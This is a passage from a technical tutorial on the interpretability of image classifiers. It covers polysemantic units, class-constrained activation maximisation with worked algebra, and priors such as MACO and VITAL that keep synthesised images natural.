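"Greenhouse" ranks second by activation, but the unit barely affects the greenhouse score. The unit is strongly active on photographs of vases, yet it lowers the vase score. Training can produce this result if the network often partly mistakes flowers without vases for vases, because each such mistake lowers the unit's weight for the vase class.

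Jacamar photographs rarely excite the unit, so "jacamar" would not appear among the top images, but the jacamar weight is the largest of the six. If activation maximisation drives the unit to 20, the unit adds 12 to the jacamar score and only 10 to the hummingbird score. Before choosing a unit, one should therefore check both the mean contribution, which shows which classes the unit helps on real photographs, and the weights, which show which scores it will raise in a synthesised image.

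A unit's contributions also have to be compared across classes, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A simple correction is to subtract the unit's average weight over all classes from its weight for each class. If that average were 0.4, the unit would give "bee" no advantage over a typical class, even though it contributes 2.00 to that class's score.

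For units in earlier layers, the gradient of the class score with respect to the unit's activation can replace the weight, although it varies from image to image. *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) ranked units by this gradient and found an average rank correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class, compared with 0.076 between images of different classes. It is therefore reasonable to average the gradient within a class, but each class needs its own ranking.

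### Whether the top images form separate groups

The next step is to see whether the unit's classes have something in common. *DUNE* (2026) adapts a measure from Dreyer and colleagues. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, converts each of the unit's 30 top images into a vector. K-means then divides the vectors into two clusters, and the measure is one minus the similarity of the clusters' centres. A high value suggests that the unit has two separate meanings. But k-means will split any 30 images in two, even if they all show the same kind of object, so the value means little without a baseline.

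The Polysemanticity Index, from an August 2025 preprint, tries to provide one. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, take the 50 image patches from Tiny-ImageNet that most excite a ResNet-50 unit and describe them with CLIP. They then combine three kinds of evidence:

- $S$ measures how well the patches separate into clusters. For each patch, it compares the mean distance $a$ to its own cluster with the mean distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Gupta and Kumar average this over the patches and keep the best result for two to five clusters.
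- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the class labels, using normalised mutual information. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if cluster and class are independent.
- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the gap in CLIP similarity between the best and second-best of 1,602 text prompts, averaged over the clusters.

Each raw score is converted to a $z$-score using the mean and standard deviation of 20 randomised versions of it. A logistic function then maps the $z$-score to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The index is the product of the three resulting numbers, so a unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.125.

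Gupta and Kumar report that the index separates real units from randomised data with an AUROC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the stage before, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also give 0.599 for the last stage and don't explain the discrepancy. The median index in the last stage was above the 75th percentile of the stage before. Unit 1680, which scored high, split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage, while unit 1721 scored lower and consistently responded to dog faces.

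The calibration of $S$ has a problem. Its randomised versions are random rotations of the CLIP vectors, but rotation preserves all distances between patches, so it should leave $S$ unchanged. The reported AUROC of 1.000 for $S$ alone is hard to reconcile with this. The description of $D$ as "distinctness" is also misleading, because $D$ never compares one cluster with another. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog face" would score well.

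Gupta and Kumar tested the clusters on ten high-scoring units by replacing the most exciting patch in an image with a different one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range. A patch from a different cluster of the same unit lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated unit. Pasting a matching patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position. These results show that the content of the patches drives the unit's activation. But if a unit has two meanings, a patch from either cluster should excite it, so the drop for the other cluster is puzzling. The drop may occur because the pasted patch fits badly with its new surroundings.

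The rankings also depend on the settings. The rank correlation with the original index was only about 0.42 with 40 patches instead of 50, and about 0.21 with ten. Changing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for $D$. The index is better for choosing units to inspect than for deciding whether a particular unit is polysemantic.

Even well-separated clusters may be facets of one class. If all 50 patches show bell peppers, some red and some green, $Q$ is 0 because every patch has the same label. All the randomised versions of $Q$ are also 0, so the calibrated value is 0.5, and a unit with high values for $S$ and $D$ could still get an index near 0.5. Gupta and Kumar advise looking at the three values separately, which would reveal this case. Another check is to cluster photographs of a single class in the same way and measure how far apart its facets are.

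The opposite mistake is to treat one low-level feature as several meanings. For example, the clock faces and combination locks of ResNet-50's unit 1506 could form two neat clusters with different labels and names even if the unit responds to the round outline in both. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes similarly ordinary features in one layer of GoogLeNet, where the four units most relevant to "strawberry" respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and natural objects with a triangular shape. None of the index's three scores can rule out such a shared feature.

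Editing the photographs can help show which feature activates a unit. *LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to remove a named object while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching ResNet-50 unit to nearly zero. To test for the round outline, one could keep the outlines of the clocks and locks but blank out everything inside them. If the unit stays active for both, it is probably responding to the outline. One could test the fc6 "turtle and diver" unit in a similar way by removing the animals and people but leaving the water.

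### Changing the unit and watching the classes

Changing a penultimate unit's activation by $\Delta$ directly changes each class score by $w_{cj}\Delta$, and the softmax gives the new probabilities. But a class's probability can be misleading on its own because, as *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) also points out, it depends on the other classes too.

Suppose that the invented flower unit has an activation of 6 on a hummingbird photograph, and that the scores are 10 for "hummingbird", 9 for "jacamar", 6 for "bee" and much lower for all other classes. Setting the unit to zero lowers the first three scores to 7.0, 5.4 and 3.6. The probability of "hummingbird" rises from about 72% to 81%, even though its score falls by 3 points, because the score for "jacamar" falls by 3.6. Someone who looked only at the probability would wrongly conclude that the unit lowers the "hummingbird"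 score.

Removing units can also show how much a class depends on them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. Units important to many classes also tended to match a single nameable concept better than the others. A snow detector may serve many scenes and still have one clear meaning, so the number of classes a unit serves is a poor guide to whether it is polysemantic.

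In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) changed the image along with the unit's activation. They used linear regression to map the 2,048 penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 to the input code of StyleGAN-XL, which generates images of ImageNet classes. Starting from a generated image, they changed one activation, generated the corresponding new image and classified it. They did this for every unit, with 100 starting images from each of five dog classes. A unit counted as relevant to a class if changing its activation shifted that class's probability by more than 0.15 on average.

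Some units passed this threshold for only one breed, and a few passed it for several. The unit shared by the most breeds strongly affected Chihuahuas, Weimaraners, pugs and schnauzers, but not Border collies. Changing such units altered features like colour or snout length, and could change the predicted class. In the *Supplementary Material*, Wehrheim and colleagues show that unit 1113 matters for Chihuahuas but not for Weimaraners, and that its effect varies between images of the same breed. An average of 0.15 could therefore come from a small change in every image or a large change in a few.

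These results show that similar classes share units, but a unit for snout length is not polysemantic just because several breeds have snouts. The test included only dogs, so a unit that also served boats would not have stood out. The method also measures something different from the arithmetic above, because the new image can change many other units when it passes through the classifier. Because all the images are generated, the method may miss anything StyleGAN-XL draws badly.

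### Whether to go on, add a constraint or split the unit

If the unit's weight to the target class is below its average weight, another unit is a better choice, even if many images of the class rank near the top. In the table, this would rule out "vase".

Using the unit alone makes sense only if the target class clearly leads in both mean contribution and weight, and any clusters among the top images are facets of that class. This will be uncommon near the output, given how unreliable even the most selective hidden units were in AlexNet.

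If several classes have large positive weights, the synthesis needs a class constraint. For example, raising the flower unit's activation favours jacamars and bees as well as hummingbirds. The constraint is especially necessary when the classes share an attribute, because the unit then has no distinct features to separate.

Splitting the unit is worthwhile when its top images form groups that remain distinct after checks for facets and shared low-level features, and when the aim is to see which part of its response supports the target class. If the aim is only to generate an image of that class, a class constraint is simpler and should come first. Splitting can follow if the image still mixes the groups.

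## Adding a class constraint to the synthesis

The classifier will not necessarily label an image made by raising the flower unit alone as a hummingbird, a jacamar or a bee, because the other units change too. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) compared its images of penultimate-layer units with those Singla and Feizi had made by increasing the same units' activations with little constraint. Singla and Feizi's images reached higher activations but mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in the class associated with the unit.

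Synthesising a hummingbird therefore requires an objective that depends partly on the class. Gradient ascent allows many such objectives. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) formulates activation maximisation for any differentiable function of all the classifier's activations, which includes the sum of a hidden unit's activation and a class score. It is harder to find a function that selects the class without switching off the unit.

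### Why the contribution cannot select a class

The contribution $w_{tj} h_j$ of unit $j$ to the target class $t$ seems a natural thing to maximise, since it involves both the unit and the class. But training has already fixed the weight. If the weight is positive, then

$$w_{tj}\, h_j(x) - R(x) = w_{tj}\left[\,h_j(x) - \frac{R(x)}{w_{tj}}\,\right]$$

and maximising the contribution is the same as maximising the activation with a prior of a different strength. The flower unit has weights of 0.5 to "hummingbird" and 0.4 to "bee", so the prior counts 2 times as much in one case and 2.5 times as much in the other. Without a prior, the two objectives have exactly the same maxima. If the weight is negative, maximising the contribution means minimising the activation.

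This is also mostly true in fc6, where the gradient of the class score replaces the weight. Only linear layers and ReLUs follow fc6 in AlexNet, so this gradient stays constant until some fc7 unit switches on or off. Between switches, a step that raises the product of gradient and activation has the same direction as one that raises the activation alone, or the opposite direction if the gradient is negative.

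The selection must therefore come from other units. The class score has two parts:

$$z_t = w_{tj}\, h_j + \Big(\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ti}\, h_i + b_t\Big)$$

Once the unit's activation is fixed, so is its contribution to every class, so only the part in brackets can change which class has the highest score.

### A weighted sum

The simplest constraint adds the class score to the unit's activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,h_j(x) + k\, z_t(x) - R(x)\,\big]$$

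The number $k$ sets how much activation one point of class score is worth. At $k = 0$ the result is the image for the unit alone, and as $k$ grows it approaches the image for the class alone. Inserting the score formula and dropping the constant shows what happens in between:

$$(1 + k\, w_{tj})\, h_j + k \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ti}\, h_i - R$$

If the unit's weight to the target class is positive, the class term also favors a higher activation of the unit. If the weight is negative, the two terms conflict, and once $k$ exceeds $1/|w_{tj}|$ the objective favors a lower activation. For example, the flower unit has a weight of −0.2 to "vase", so adding a class term for "vase" with $k$ above 5 suppresses the unit under study.

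A good value of $k$ also depends on the relative scales of the unit's activation and the class score. Each step moves the image along the unit's gradient plus $k$ times the gradient of the class score. If the class gradient is typically five times as long, the class term dominates the step even at $k = 1$. One remedy is to divide the activation and the class score by their highest values on the validation images, and another is to rescale the two gradients to equal length at each step.

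The weighted sum does not account for other classes. When the flower unit's activation is 20, the other units must add over 2 points more to "hummingbird" than to "jacamar" for "hummingbird" to score higher, ignoring the constants. This required margin grows with the flower unit's activation.

### Lowering the rival classes

A rival class $r$ can enter the objective with a minus sign:

$$h_j + k\,(z_t - z_r) - R$$

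The unit's coefficient is now $1 + k\,(w_{tj} - w_{rj})$. If the unit has equal weights to both classes, its contributions to the two scores cancel, and the class term acts only through other units. Any visual feature that raises both scores equally also cancels. For a unit that responds to turtles and divers, subtracting the diver score from the turtle score should remove most of the reward for blue water, if water raises both scores about equally. The subtraction can also make the unit's coefficient negative. The flower unit's weight to "jacamar" exceeds its weight to "hummingbird" by 0.1, so the objective suppresses the unit when $k$ is above 10.

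If the rival class to subtract is not obvious, one can subtract the highest-scoring rival at each step or use $\log P_t$ as the class term. Maximizing $\log P_t$ lowers the scores of the likeliest rivals most. Its value cannot exceed zero, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the target's probability is close to one, so the unit's activation then mainly drives the optimization. With a raw class score, the optimization continues to favor stronger evidence for the class even when the target is already far ahead of its rivals.

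In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising "impala" while lowering "hartebeest" to study how the network tells the two antelopes apart, but they show no result. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) had come close to trying this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Many of their class images were hard to tell apart, such as those for baboon and macaque. For Indian and African elephants, neither the synthesised images nor the training photographs showed a clear difference. Maximising the probability instead of the score gave distinct patterns for the two elephants, but they did not publish these pictures and said that interpreting them would take further work. The network may separate similar classes by features that a person would not recognise.

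Augustin and colleagues generated a photograph of a class, then altered it to raise one classifier's probability for that class and lower another's. When they compared a standard vision transformer with a version trained to resist small pixel changes, the objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard classifier's confidence fell to zero. With another pair, the procedure produced images of waffles that a CLIP-based classifier labelled "waffle iron".

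Augustin and colleagues point out that forcing a disagreement shifts the focus away from typical examples of the class. Subtracting a rival class probably carries a similar risk, because an image that exaggerates the differences between a hummingbird and a jacamar may be a poor picture of an ordinary hummingbird.

### Requiring a minimum lead

Instead of trading activation against class score, the synthesis can treat the class as a condition:

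$$\max_x \; h_j(x) - R(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_t(x) - z_c(x) \ge m \;\text{ for every class } c \neq t$$

The unit's activation then rises only as far as the margin $m$ allows. Under the softmax, a margin of $m$ makes every other class at most $e^{-m}$ times as probable as the target. If all 999 other classes were at that limit, the target's probability would be $1/(1 + 999\,e^{-m})$, so guaranteeing 50% takes a margin of about 6.9. Usually only a few classes come close to the target, so a smaller margin gives the same probability.

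Gradient ascent cannot enforce such a condition directly, but it can work with a penalty:

$$h_j - \rho \sum_{c \neq t} \max(0,\; m - z_t + z_c) - R$$

Each term of the sum is zero while the target leads class $c$ by at least $m$, so when this holds for all classes, only the unit and the prior steer the image. If the lead over a class falls below $m$, that class's term steers the image toward restoring it. The strength $\rho$ has to be large enough that the penalty for losing a point of margin exceeds the resulting gain in the unit's activation, so one can start low and increase $\rho$ until the condition is met. If no value of $\rho$ is enough, the condition may be impossible to satisfy. A weighted sum doesn't reveal this, because it returns an image in every case.

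### The two-unit network

The constructed network with classes A, B and C shows how these objectives differ. Its scores are $z_A = h_1 - h_2$, $z_B = h_2 - h_1$ and $z_C = h_1 + h_2 - 1$. Suppose that both activations lie between 0 and 1, that each pair of values in that range is produced by some image, and that there is no prior. The aim is to excite unit 1, which raises the scores of A and C and lowers that of B.

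| Objective | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | any value | A or C |
| $h_1 + z_A$ | 1 | 0 | A |
| $h_1 + z_C$ | 1 | 1 | C |
| $h_1 + 0.5\, z_B$ | 1 | 1 | C |
| $h_1 + 2\, z_B$ | 0 | 1 | B |
| $h_1 + \log P_B$ | 0.34 | 1 | B |
| $h_1$, with B ahead by at least 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1 | B |

Maximising unit 1 alone leaves unit 2 undetermined. The image belongs to A if $h_2$ is below 0.5 and to C if it is above, so in practice the class would depend on the starting image and the prior. Adding the score of A or C to the objective determines the class, and any positive $k$ gives the same result. Subtracting the rival class's score also works. The difference $z_A - z_C$ is $1 - 2h_2$, which does not contain $h_1$, so the class term controls unit 2 and the activation term controls unit 1.

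It is harder to synthesize an image that activates unit 1 and belongs to B. The objective $h_1 + k z_B$ equals $(1-k)\,h_1 + k\,h_2$. At $k = 0.5$, both coefficients are positive, so both units go to 1 and the network classifies the image as C. At $k = 1$, the objective no longer depends on $h_1$. At $k = 2$, the coefficient of $h_1$ is −1, so the image belongs to B but unit 1 is inactive.

Images of class B with an active unit 1 exist in this network, because B leads whenever $h_1$ is below 0.5 and $h_2$ is larger than $h_1$. No value of $k$ produces them, because the linear objective pushes each activation to one end of its range, but the margin does. B's lead over C is $1 - 2h_1$, so a margin of 0.2 holds unit 1 at 0.4, and the lead over A is large enough once $h_2$ reaches 0.5. In the penalty form, any $\rho$ above 0.5 gives this result. No image can satisfy a margin above 1.

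Using the log-probability also gives a compromise, because it falls faster as $h_1$ rises. At $k = 1$, the gain from raising $h_1$ balances the loss in log-probability at $h_1 = 0.34$, where B has a probability of 50%. This compromise exists only for $k$ between about 0.87 and 1.49. Below that range C is more probable than B, and above it unit 1 is inactive.

In a real network, the activations are not linear in the pixels, and many combinations of activations may not occur in any natural image. Optimizing a weighted sum can therefore stop at an intermediate point, and a margin that seems modest may be reachable only with a meaningless pattern of pixels.

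### Exciting two units at once

These objectives follow from the algebra. Published experiments have tested similar objectives, but apparently not the exact combination of a hidden unit and a class score from the same classifier. In the closest experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried to activate two class outputs of CaffeNet together, using a generator network as the prior. When they simply added the two activations, one often dominated. For example, if "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the image shows only a pepper. This happens because an increase in either output raises the sum equally, so the search increases the one that is easier to activate.

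They therefore added a penalty on the gap between the two outputs, here called $a$ and $b$. Leaving out the prior, the objective is

$$a + b - \gamma\,|a - b| = (1 - \gamma)\max(a, b) + (1 + \gamma)\min(a, b)$$

The right-hand side follows from the left by algebra and shows how the penalty works. At $\gamma = 1$, the objective is twice the lower activation, so raising the higher activation does not improve it. When $\gamma$ is above 1, raising the higher activation makes the objective worse.

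Some pairs of classes merged into a single object. "Goldfish" and "brambling", a kind of finch, gave a red brambling, and "gazelle" and "brambling" gave a bird with a gazelle's horns. In other images the two objects kept their own forms, as with a brambling sitting on a dining table. Adding "candles" to "American lobster" produced people eating lobster from a plate, rather than the burning lobster one might have expected. "Castle" and "candles", an example in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, gave what looked like a castle on fire, while "piano" and "candles" gave a candle on a piano. The castle and piano images both strongly excite the "candles" output.

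These pictures suggest that a second target can determine which facet of the first appears, as a class constraint is supposed to do for a shared unit. But the evidence is limited, because the pictures served partly as art and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often a pair failed. Both targets were also class outputs, which tend to be less polysemantic than hidden units.

Applying the balancing penalty to a hidden unit and a class score requires first putting them on a common scale. If the unit rarely exceeds 8 and the class score often reaches 25, a value of 8 is high for the unit but not for the class score. The penalty also ignores any third class. In the two-unit network, for example, balancing $h_1$ against $z_B$ leads to activations of 0.5 and 1, where classes B and C have equal scores.

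In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues added a hidden unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also blended pairs of units gradually, with an extra term to keep activations in lower layers similar so that the objects would line up. Neither experiment included a class score. Olah and colleagues say they have almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

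Another related method, faceted feature visualisation, comes from research on units in CLIP. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Gabriel Goh with developing it. *Multimodal Neurons*, a set of slides about that work, outlines the method. One trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that recognises a facet such as faces or text, and adds it to the unit's objective. A class score is also a weighted sum of activations, so if the probe used the penultimate layer and had the weights of the target class, the method would be the same as maximising $h_j + k z_t$. However, a probe can be trained on any set of labelled images, so the facet can be "text" even if the classifier has no such class.

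### Summing the units behind a prediction

A class can also enter through the choice of units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* starts from a photograph and a class, and finds the six units that contribute most to the class score. It measures contribution with integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the score along a path from a baseline of zero to the actual activations, then multiply the average by the activation. For penultimate units the gradient is just the weight, so the result is the contribution $w_{cj} h_j$. The method then synthesises an image that maximises the sum of the six activations:

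$$\max_x \sum_{j \in U} h_j(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $U$ is the set of six units and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The objective contains no class score, so the classifier's response to the finished image is a fair test of whether the six units are enough to select the class. A ResNet-50 gave the synthesised image the same label as the original for 92% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. The class was always among the five most probable, and its probability was about 1.19 times its probability on the original photographs.

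The same procedure mostly failed for a vision transformer, where only 11% of the images kept their label. The figure rose to 99% after the activations had passed through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations using new units, few of which are active at once. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure to 83%. Adding up units is therefore a reasonable way to select a class in some architectures, but how well it works depends on how the network distributes the class over its units.

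The method can also make images for two classes from one photograph. When the classifier misclassified a photograph of a water snake as a stick insect, the method selected different units for each class and synthesised an image for each. The descriptions that best matched these images included "slender antennae" for the stick insect and "slithering through vegetation" for the snake. The descriptions are weaker evidence than the images because the candidates came from language models that had been given the class names.

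Maximising a sum of activations rewards only the presence of features. In the two-unit network, both units contribute for an image of C, and maximising $h_1 + h_2$ correctly leads back to C. For an image of A, only unit 1 contributes, so the sum is just $h_1$ and the result may again be A or C. A differs from C in that unit 2 is inactive, but the sum has no term for this. A class score can account for inactive units because its negative weights lower the score when those units are active.

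The sum also poses a problem for someone studying a particular shared unit, because it can be large while that unit's activation is low. The other five units may account for all of it. Including the unit in the set makes the image more likely to activate it but does not guarantee that it will.

### Taking the class from the starting image

A starting image can also bias the synthesis toward the class, but the averaged images that Nguyen and colleagues started from in their multifaceted study only weakly constrained the results for the "something underwater" unit.

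Augustin and colleagues used a text-to-image model as the prior. To make a typical picture for a unit, they had a vision-language model list the objects in the training images that activated the unit most strongly. They generated photographs of each object and started the optimisation from the text prompt whose images had the highest average activation. This settles the choice of object before the optimisation begins, and someone who wanted a different object could supply its name.

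They also started from real photographs of a class and raised or lowered a unit's activation, with a penalty on changes to the main object. For a unit linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a great deal even though the crab itself hardly changed.

Starting from a photograph preserves the object much more reliably than a high class score does. But it is not strictly a class constraint, since the objective does not require a high score and the crab comes from the photograph. The method shows what the unit adds to or removes from a picture of the class, but not what would be sufficient for the classifier to label an image a fiddler crab.

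### Checking the result

An image made with only one value of $k$ is hard to judge. It is better to start at $k = 0$ and then increase $k$ in steps, for example by doubling a small initial value, while keeping the prior and the starting image the same. Each step should record the unit's activation, the target score and the target's lead over its strongest rival. If the unit supports the target, the activation and the lead should both be high over some range of $k$. A sudden change from the wrong class to an inactive unit suggests a conflict like the one between unit 1 and class B. Using a margin may then give a compromise, but another unit is usually a better choice.

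The constrained image also needs two comparison images, one for the unit alone and one for the class alone. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a standard objective for the latter:

$$\max_x \; \log P_t(x) - \lambda\, \|x\|^2$$

This simple prior produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Comparing one of them with an image made under a strong generative prior would mainly show the difference between the priors, so the class-only, unit-only and constrained images should all use the same prior. If the constrained image looks like the class-only image, the unit has added nothing visible. If it looks like the unit-only image, and the target class already scores highest on that image, the constraint was unnecessary.

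The unit's activation means little on its own. It is useful to compare it with the unit's natural maximum, which is its highest value on any validation image, and with its highest value on images of the target class. In the two-unit network, an activation of 0.4 is only 40% of what unit 1 can reach, so the image shows little about what activates the unit most. A value far above the natural maximum is also a warning sign, as Singla and Feizi's images suggest. Replacing $h_j$ in the objective with the smaller of $h_j$ and its natural maximum can prevent such values, because exceeding the maximum then does not improve the objective.

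When tuning their method, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was. The two therefore need to be assessed separately, and the clearest image in a large batch may activate the unit only weakly.

Running the synthesis from several random starts shows how far the objective determines the image. If the unit-only images come out as different classes, the unit alone does not select one. Getting the same class every time is less informative, because different starts often converge on similar images. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists ways to increase variety, such as adding noise at every step or blocking some of the network's paths when computing the gradient.

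*Feature Visualization* uses a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from each other. With this term, optimizing for the unit shared by cats, foxes and cars produced images of all three. The term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, only because they make the images differ, so it is safer for finding candidate classes than for making the final picture.

### When the class score rises without the unit or the object

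Even if an image strongly activates the unit and the target class leads by a wide margin, the unit may contribute little to the classification. For example, the image can contain a red flower that activates the flower unit and, next to it, a hummingbird that activates the other units that determine the class.

Setting the unit to zero shows how much the class prediction depends on it. If the class still ranks first afterwards, as "hummingbird" did in the earlier example, the image depicts the class and also activates the unit, but it does not show that the unit causes the classification.

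A stricter objective could require the target to lose its lead over some rival when the unit is set to zero. This is possible only if the unit has a larger weight to the target than to that rival. For "hummingbird", the flower unit could be decisive against "bee" but never against "jacamar". This condition, too, follows only from the algebra, and the objective would probably favour images in which the target barely wins.

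The class score can also rise because of a spurious feature. Augustin and colleagues started from images of a fireboat and an American alligator and maximised a combination of penultimate-layer units linked to "great white shark". The water's surface changed and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing in either picture looked like a shark.

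Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs like those of the feeders for 100 ImageNet classes. They also automatically added spurious features to other images, which changed the prediction of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. A natural-looking picture can therefore satisfy a class constraint without containing an object of that class.

The same thing happened when Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images for a captioning network. Their images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed only branches and trees. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still included a bird.

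A larger $k$ or a wider margin does not solve this problem, because both favor whatever raises the score most easily. Subtracting a rival class's score helps only if the same spurious feature also raises that score, as the blue water in pictures of turtles may do for "scuba diver". A bird feeder raises the score for "hummingbird" much more than for most other classes, so subtraction would make the feeder more prominent. A picture of a feeder among red flowers, with no bird, could fully excite the flower unit and put "hummingbird" ahead by the required margin.

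## Keeping the synthesised image natural

A high class score only loosely constrains what an image shows, so much of the picture depends on the prior. A weak prior, such as a smoothness penalty, adds almost no content, but with a large modern classifier it usually leaves unrecognisable patterns. A generative model makes the picture recognisable, but it may produce a whole hummingbird when the classifier responds only to the beak or to a nearby feeder. Intermediate priors use progressively more information from real photographs, first their frequencies and then the activations they produce in the network.

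### Smoothness and random shifts

The usual smoothness penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big)$$

The total variation penalty sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Along one row, an edge from black (0) to white (1) adds 1 to the penalty, and so does a gradual change over ten pixels. A row of 224 pixels that alternates between black and white adds 223. The penalty therefore acts mostly on fine noise, but it is also large for fur and feathers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that such penalties suppress genuine detail, including edges.

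Jitter moves the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the optimisation maximises the average activation over many shifts. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its opposite when the image moves by one pixel, so it tends to lose at one step what it gained at another. A beak still excites a unit that detects beaks in either position. Small rotations and rescalings work in the same way.

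Neither technique adds content of its own to the image, which makes the result easier to attribute to the classifier. But according to Fel and colleagues, Olah and colleagues needed about a dozen kinds of transformation for networks like VGG, and no number of transformations is enough for modern architectures.

### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into these waves. Olah and colleagues optimised the wave coefficients $z$ instead of the pixels:

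$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The weights $w$ are larger for low frequencies, which form the broad shapes. By the chain rule, the gradient for each coefficient is multiplied by its weight, and converting the step back into an image multiplies it by the weight again. Under plain gradient ascent, the amplitude of a wave with weight 10 therefore changes 100 times as much per step as that of a wave with weight 1, if the gradient with respect to amplitude is the same for both. Every image remains possible, so fine detail can still appear if the gradient points towards it at many steps.

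This effect requires the weights. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits the Fourier representation with suppressing noise, but its printed algorithm has no weights. Without them, the transform only rotates the coordinate system, so plain gradient ascent takes the same path as it would with pixels, apart from the step size. Any improvement probably comes from the random transformations that the algorithm applies at each of its 1,000 steps.

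Even with weights, high frequencies eventually appear in images synthesised from deeper networks. Fel and colleagues synthesised ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class outputs and found much more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

Their remedy, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and optimises only the phases:

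$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi})$$

MACO represents an image by its Fourier magnitudes $r$ and phases $\varphi$. It fixes $r$ at the average magnitudes over a set of natural photographs and optimises only $\varphi$, because psychophysical experiments suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It has no penalty strength to tune and needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops.

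Fixing the magnitudes rules out some regular patterns as well as noise. A honeycomb that fills the picture, for example, concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so no choice of phases can produce one from an average spectrum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, including one that reveals a spurious feature, may need an unnatural spectrum.

Techniques that keep the image natural can also lower its class score. In a test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing first a transparency mask, then the crops and then the noise raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7, but made the images less like real photographs of the class, as measured by activations in the network's intermediate layers. The mask had little to do with this, since it only hides areas that the optimisation hardly changed.

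In one study, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which copy activated a class output more. Compared with images made by Olah and colleagues' method, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 with the mask and 1.9 without it. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing none. The study tested only class outputs, so the result may not carry over to hidden units.

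### Matching the activations of real photographs

DeepInversion, which Hongxu Yin and colleagues published in 2020, uses the running mean and variance of each feature map over the training images, which many classifiers store in their batch normalisation layers. It optimises a batch of images for their class scores and penalises any difference between the batch's statistics and the stored ones. The method needs no photographs, but it cannot be used on models without batch normalisation, such as standard vision transformers.

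The stored statistics describe all classes together, so they are hard to match with a single image. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, measured the effect for a ResNet-50 by using CLIP to classify the synthesised images. CLIP correctly classified 29.9% of the images made in batches of 64 and 4.7% of those made one at a time. The ResNet-50 classified every image correctly in both cases.

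Their own method, VITAL, gives up maximisation. It changes an image until the activations in each feature map have the same distribution as in a set of reference photographs. The sort-matching loss does this in four steps:

1. Sort the values of the map for each reference photograph, then average the sorted lists.
2. Rank the values of the same map for the synthesised image.
3. Give each position the target value of the same rank.
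4. Average the squared differences between the values and their targets.

Suppose a map has four positions, and two reference photographs give it the values (0, 6, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 2). The average sorted list is 0, 0.5, 1.5, 5. If the synthesised image has the values (9, 0, 8, 7), its targets are (5, 0, 1.5, 0.5) and the loss is about 25.1. Each reference contains the pattern strongly in one place and the synthesised image contains it in three, so the loss pushes the 8 and the 7 down harder than the 9. This is how VITAL discourages the repeated patterns that activation maximisation tends to produce.

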